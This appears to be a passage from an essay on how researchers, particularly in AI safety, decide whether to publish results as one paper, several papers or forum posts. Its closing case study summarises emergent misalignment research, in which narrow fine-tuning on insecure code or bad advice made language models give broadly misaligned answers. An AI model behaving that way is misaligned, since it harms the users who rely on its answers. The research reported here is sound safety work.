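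Liu, Dehmamy and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the onset of hot streaks across artistic, cultural, and scientific careers*, found that scientists tended to work on varied topics and then concentrate on one as a hot streak began. A streak was 19.2% more likely than the baseline to begin with that switch, and less likely than the baseline to begin after variety or focus alone. This is close to what Carlini does when he writes good-enough papers until one leads to something important. The cause could partly run the other way, though, because a scientist whose paper has just done well has good reason to stay with its topic. The finding also doesn't count against splitting work into several papers, since concentrating on a topic usually means publishing several papers about it.

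More ambitious work doesn't reliably get more citations either. *Tenure and Research Trajectories* (Tripodi, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) followed 12,611 US academics for five years on either side of tenure. Tenure gives academics a job for life, which removes much of the pressure to publish. After tenure, their work became more novel, but they wrote fewer papers that reached the top 5% by citations. Their most cited paper tended to come before tenure, so the random-impact rule fails for this group. *Quantifying the dynamics of peak innovation in scientific careers* (2023) also found that scientists were more innovative in periods when they published little, but their work had less impact.

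### Projects instead of papers

Khattab (2024), in *On Impactful AI Research*, advises doctoral students to "invest in projects, not papers." He uses "project" to mean a large problem that a student works on for years, ideally while maintaining software that other people use. His main example is ColBERT, his model for searching large collections of text. In late 2019, search systems built on the language model BERT could take 30 seconds to answer a query. By 2024, much better ones took 30 milliseconds.

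ColBERT began as one paper in early 2020 and had grown to about ten by 2024, on subjects such as training, memory use and speed. This is splitting in the neutral sense, but each paper improved a tool people already used. Khattab also tells students not to wait until they have solved the whole problem to release the first paper. ColBERT is still in use, with over 10 million downloads in May 2026 alone, according to Woods (2026) in *Solving AI’s ‘Last Mile’ Problem with MIT CSAIL Assistant Professor Omar Khattab*.

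Khattab accepts that new students need a couple of papers to learn the craft and show progress. After that, he says, producing the next one quickly is "just not that important." Some junior researchers disagreed when discussing the essay on the forum Hacker News. One replied that "my supervisor only cares about paper count." Others said that the committees deciding their careers would treat a year without a paper as wasted. Another commenter described students who hold out for a world-changing project and three years later have published nothing and lost their motivation. These anecdotes are anonymous, but they fit what Kann and colleagues reported about hiring in NLP.

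Carlini's success rate shows why a student might worry about finishing no papers. If each start independently has a one-in-five chance of becoming a paper, a student with time for five starts has a 33% (0.8⁵) chance of finishing none. A professor with ten such students can expect six or seven of them to publish something, which may be enough for the professor but leaves three or four students without a paper. A student can reduce the risk by working on a safer paper alongside the ambitious one, much as Carlini does.

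## How AI safety researchers are advised to package their work

AI safety researchers need papers to get jobs too, but many care most about whether their work makes AI less dangerous. Some expect very capable AI within a few years, so a late result may be no use. Their colleagues also read and discuss forum posts, so researchers can share a finding without writing a paper.

### Short timelines and forum posts

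Jacob Hilton, who runs the non-profit Alignment Research Center, says in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* that short timelines put people off writing papers. Someone who expects artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most mental work as well as people) within two years may feel they should be acting rather than "standing around writing." Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the safety organisation Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which at the frontier of AI is like three years elsewhere.

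If time is that short, waiting to combine results wastes much of the time in which they could be used. Suppose the three colleagues finish their detection method after four months, the analysis after eight and the benchmark after twelve. Suppose also that the three results are equally useful, and remain so until much more capable AI makes them obsolete. If that happens two years after the colleagues start, releasing each result when it is ready gives 20 + 16 + 12 = 48 months of use. Releasing all three in one paper after a year gives 3 × 12 = 36, so combining them would have to make them a third more useful to justify the wait. If the AI takes ten years to arrive, the totals are 336 and 324, and the combined paper needs to be only about 4% more useful.

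But the colleagues can release three results without writing three papers. Some safety researchers publish first on LessWrong, a forum popular with people who work on AI alignment, or on its more selective offshoot, the AI Alignment Forum. Readers there often reply quickly and in detail. The colleagues could post the method in month four and still write one paper in month twelve. Short timelines are a better argument for sharing results early than for splitting them into several papers.

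Researchers who rely on forum posts reach mostly like-minded readers. Transformer argues that safety researchers, many of whom live, work and socialise together, can mistake groupthink for truth. Researchers in natural language processing have complained that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability, which studies the internal workings of AI models, ignore mainstream academic venues and so reinvent existing methods. According to David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, safety researchers outside universities say they don't publish in those venues because everyone they want to talk to already works with them, they don't know how to write machine learning papers, and they are too busy.

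Transformer concedes that peer review in computer science is slow and often poor, and that some reviewers have ChatGPT do their reviews. But a reviewer who doesn't share the authors' assumptions may catch mistakes that their friends miss, and outsiders are more likely to trust work that has passed such a review. This matters most for a group's main claims, so the three colleagues could leave their minor findings in forum posts and submit for peer review the results they want outsiders to believe.

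### The case for a few excellent papers

Advice to doctoral students in AI safety tends to favour a few excellent papers over a long list. One reason is that a candidate's job talk and interviews will probably matter more than their CV, and a good job talk needs a couple of results that people remember. The advice is therefore to have one main project, as first author, and one side project at a time. A thesis then contains two or three major contributions, each roughly equal to a paper.

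This leaves out how candidates get invited to give a job talk. Committees usually shortlist candidates from their CVs, where the number of papers counts for more. Kann and colleagues complained about this in NLP hiring. A student may therefore need enough papers to get an interview, as well as one outstanding paper to do well in it.

Very junior researchers, however, should balance work on important, difficult problems with smaller results that are within reach, because they are unlikely to solve such problems easily. An outstanding job on a medium-sized project is also far better than an average job on a large one, so a student can follow all of this advice without ever writing an especially big paper.

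Another argument for ambition is that a small share of safety research has most of the impact. Research depends on time, drive, computing power, collaborators, creativity and research taste (the ability to judge in advance which problems will prove worthwhile). Most researchers would have fairly similar impact if these factors added together, but small advantages compound if they multiply. Someone 20% better than average in all six would then have about three times the average impact (1.2⁶), while someone with excellent taste but no time would have none.

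Splitting a project into two papers can reduce its total impact if the qualities of a paper multiply. Suppose a paper's impact is its importance times its rigour, clarity and timeliness, and that each half is 20% worse than the whole on all four. Each half then has 0.8⁴, or 41%, of the impact of the whole, and the two together have 82%. The split would break even if each half were about 16% worse on each quality. But splitting often makes papers clearer and more timely, so the two papers can easily have more impact together than the single paper would.

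Nobody has measured how much a safety paper reduces the risk from AI, so the claim that a few works matter most rests on this kind of reasoning and on how unequal success is elsewhere in research. The claim is a good reason to choose important problems but a weaker reason to hold results back, because early research also becomes more valuable as other people build on it. A researcher who believes that impact is very unequal might publish a useful tool at once and spend the next year on the hardest question it raises.

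### Small projects while learning

Mechanistic interpretability is a relatively easy field to enter, because many experiments are quick and need little computing power. One plan for newcomers is to spend at most a month on the basics, then two to four weeks on throwaway projects of one to five days each. They then work in sprints of one or two weeks. At the end of each sprint, they drop the project unless it is going very well, in which case they expand it into a full project.

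The plan starts small because beginners get feedback on some research skills faster than on others. They find out within minutes or hours whether an experiment's code works, but it takes weeks to learn whether they were right to continue with a project and months to learn whether the original idea was good. A beginner can do four to twenty mini-projects in four working weeks, which gives them a lot of practice at the skills with fast feedback. For the skills with slow feedback, they can borrow an idea from a mentor or extend a published paper.

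Most of these mini-projects should never become papers. They teach a skill or show whether an idea deserves more time, so even one that fails after two days is useful. Several successful ones may belong in the same paper. For example, the three colleagues might spend three days testing a crude detector, a week trying it on subtler falsehoods and another week repeating the tests on a second language model. All of that is evidence for one claim, so publishing it as three papers would be salami slicing.

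A beginner who finds something interesting should write it up, since public work is the best evidence of ability that someone without a reputation can offer. A blog post, preprint or workshop paper is enough to build some career capital, so the beginner doesn't need to stretch two weeks' work into a main-track paper.

Researchers in AI governance, who study how governments and companies should manage AI, can take a similar approach from the "lean startup" method in business, in which a startup tests a rough version of its product on customers before spending money on the full one. A new researcher can likewise write down at least ten project ideas and ask someone experienced to pick the best. If four in five of a beginner's ideas are bad and the ideas are independent, a list of ten has an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of containing at least one good idea, compared with 20% for a single idea. The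 list only helps if the experienced researcher can recognise a good idea.

A doctoral student in AI governance spent a day collecting tweets reacting to OpenAI's announcement of its language model GPT-2. Colleagues were surprisingly excited by the collection, so the student ran a few regressions on it and then began a case study of GPT-2 for the doctorate. The rough version was only for colleagues. Work meant for publication should go through many drafts, because busy people ignore work below a certain standard.

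Critics say this approach teaches beginners to please senior researchers, who may have the wrong priorities, especially in a young field that hasn't settled on its main questions. One critic suspects that quantum computing would have developed much sooner if physicists hadn't steered students away from foundational questions. Others reply that almost all new students have bad ideas, often because they don't know what other people have already done. Early readers can be wrong, though. The student who collected the tweets later shared another idea and got a lukewarm response. He or she wrote the paper anyway, and people became enthusiastic when they saw the first draft.

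### What belongs in the finished paper

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind who has supervised more than 20 papers, thinks a paper should make one to three specific claims that fit a single theme. Carlini's rule is slightly stricter, allowing exactly one idea. In *Highly Opinionated Advice on How to Write ML Papers*, Nanda reasons that readers rarely remember more than a few sentences, so authors should choose those sentences and cut whatever doesn't support them or move it to an appendix. Nanda thinks one important claim is enough for a great paper if the evidence is strong.

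Nanda's own paper on grokking tested the limit of how much fits in one paper. In grokking, a neural network first memorises its training examples and then, much later and apparently suddenly, learns the general rule. Nanda and co-authors worked out the algorithm that a tiny network used for modular addition (arithmetic that wraps around like the hours on a clock). They also showed that the network had been building this algorithm gradually, well before its performance jumped. Nanda calls this "more like two papers", which the group had to fit within the page limit for one.

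It made sense to keep them together because the researchers could track the algorithm's growth only once they knew what the algorithm was. A second paper would have had to explain the algorithm again. By the same reasoning, the three colleagues should be slower to separate their analysis from the detection method than to separate the benchmark, which readers can understand and use without knowing how the method works.

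Nanda also warns that the demand for novelty rewards ambitious but shaky claims over simple, rigorous ones. A careful test of someone else's doubtful result can add more to knowledge than a bold new paper, though reviewers often disagree. Nanda prefers to do the work with the most scientific value and adapt it for reviewers afterwards. He admits that he is in a fortunate position, since other people have real career reasons to care about publishing.

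### One project published in parts

Emergent misalignment occurs when training a language model on one narrow, harmful task makes it behave badly in unrelated situations. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) trained OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code. The model then gave misaligned answers to a set of unrelated questions about 20% of the time, compared with 0% before the training, according to Nature Asia.

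Betley and colleagues first reported emergent misalignment in 2025. Edward Turner, Anna Soligo, Nanda and colleagues then studied it and published the work in parts. Two papers appeared in June 2025. The first, with Turner as first author, was about "model organisms" for emergent misalignment, which are models that show the effect in a simple, easily studied form. The group made new training sets of bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous advice about extreme sports.

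*An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) describes how Turner's group could produce the effect with a single "rank-1" adapter. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that researchers train while leaving the original model unchanged, and rank 1 is the smallest kind. The group also reported a sharp transition between the aligned and misaligned states.

The second June paper, with Soligo as first author, studied the models' internal activity. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (Haseeb and Tahir, 2026) credits it with showing that models trained on different harmful data develop similar "directions", or patterns in this activity, associated with misalignment. Soligo and colleagues could use these directions to suppress bad behaviour across models.

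In July, Soligo and Turner were joint first authors of a LessWrong post, *Narrow misalignment is hard, emergent misalignment is easy*, on why the models don't learn only the narrow task. A model the group trained on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice gave misaligned answers to general questions about 40% of the time. When they added a penalty for changing the model's behaviour on non-medical subjects, it gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time but no misaligned answers to the general questions. When they removed the penalty and kept training, the model became generally misaligned again. The broad solution also fitted the training data better, and random changes to the trained weights harmed it less.

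A full paper followed at ICLR 2026, with the two halves of the post's title swapped. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) lists Soligo as first author. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) summarise the main finding, which is that models learn general misalignment much more easily than narrow misalignment.

Dividing the work let readers find each result in its own paper. Haseeb and Tahir, for example, used the training sets from the first June paper and took up a question the second had left open, whether the misaligned models also rely on the same components. They ranked the attention heads (components that move information between words) in three models by their contribution to misalignment. Three of the top five were the same in all three. When they replaced the top five in the finance model with the original model's versions, misaligned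 answers fell from 50.7% to 12.5%, though they tested this on only nine prompts.

Separate papers also make it easier to see which results a criticism affects. Rao and colleagues repeated the set-up of the first June paper and found that the reported transition inside the adapter did not consistently match changes in the model's behaviour. This weakens one claim in that paper but doesn't directly affect the shared directions reported in the other.

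It is harder to show that publishing early helped. Zhang and colleagues and Rao and colleagues also used the new training sets, but they and Haseeb and Tahir all published in or just before the second half of 2026. A single paper in late 2025 might have been just as useful to all of them.

The forum post had a clearer benefit, because the group got questions while the work was still under way. A reader asked why a broadly misaligned model should be better even at giving bad medical advice. One author suggested that a narrowly misaligned model must first classify a question as medical or not, and that training penalizes it heavily for the occasional confident mistake. The author added that experiments on this might become a central part of future results.

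Dividing the work also created problems for readers. The post cites both June papers, as ICML now requires of related submissions, but it relies on them for some of its methods. It also uses a slightly different set of medical advice, disclosed in a footnote, so a reader who compares its 40% figure with the June results could mistake a change in the data for a change in the effect. Someone who finds the post and the ICLR paper separately might take them for two independent confirmations of one finding.

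Other readers may miss one of the papers entirely. Haseeb and Tahir, for example, open by asking how narrow training changes behaviour so broadly. Their survey of earlier work covers both June papers but not the ICLR paper, which offers part of an answer.

The usual rules would have allowed one paper or several. The project's three main claims are that a very small adapter can cause the effect, that different misaligned models share a direction, and that the broad solution is easier to learn than the narrow one. These claims share a theme and fit Nanda's limit of three per paper, but each answers a separate question, so under Adams's test they could also be three papers. Soligo and Turner presented the July post as an update on continuing work, which a single paper would have had to leave out unless it was published later than June.
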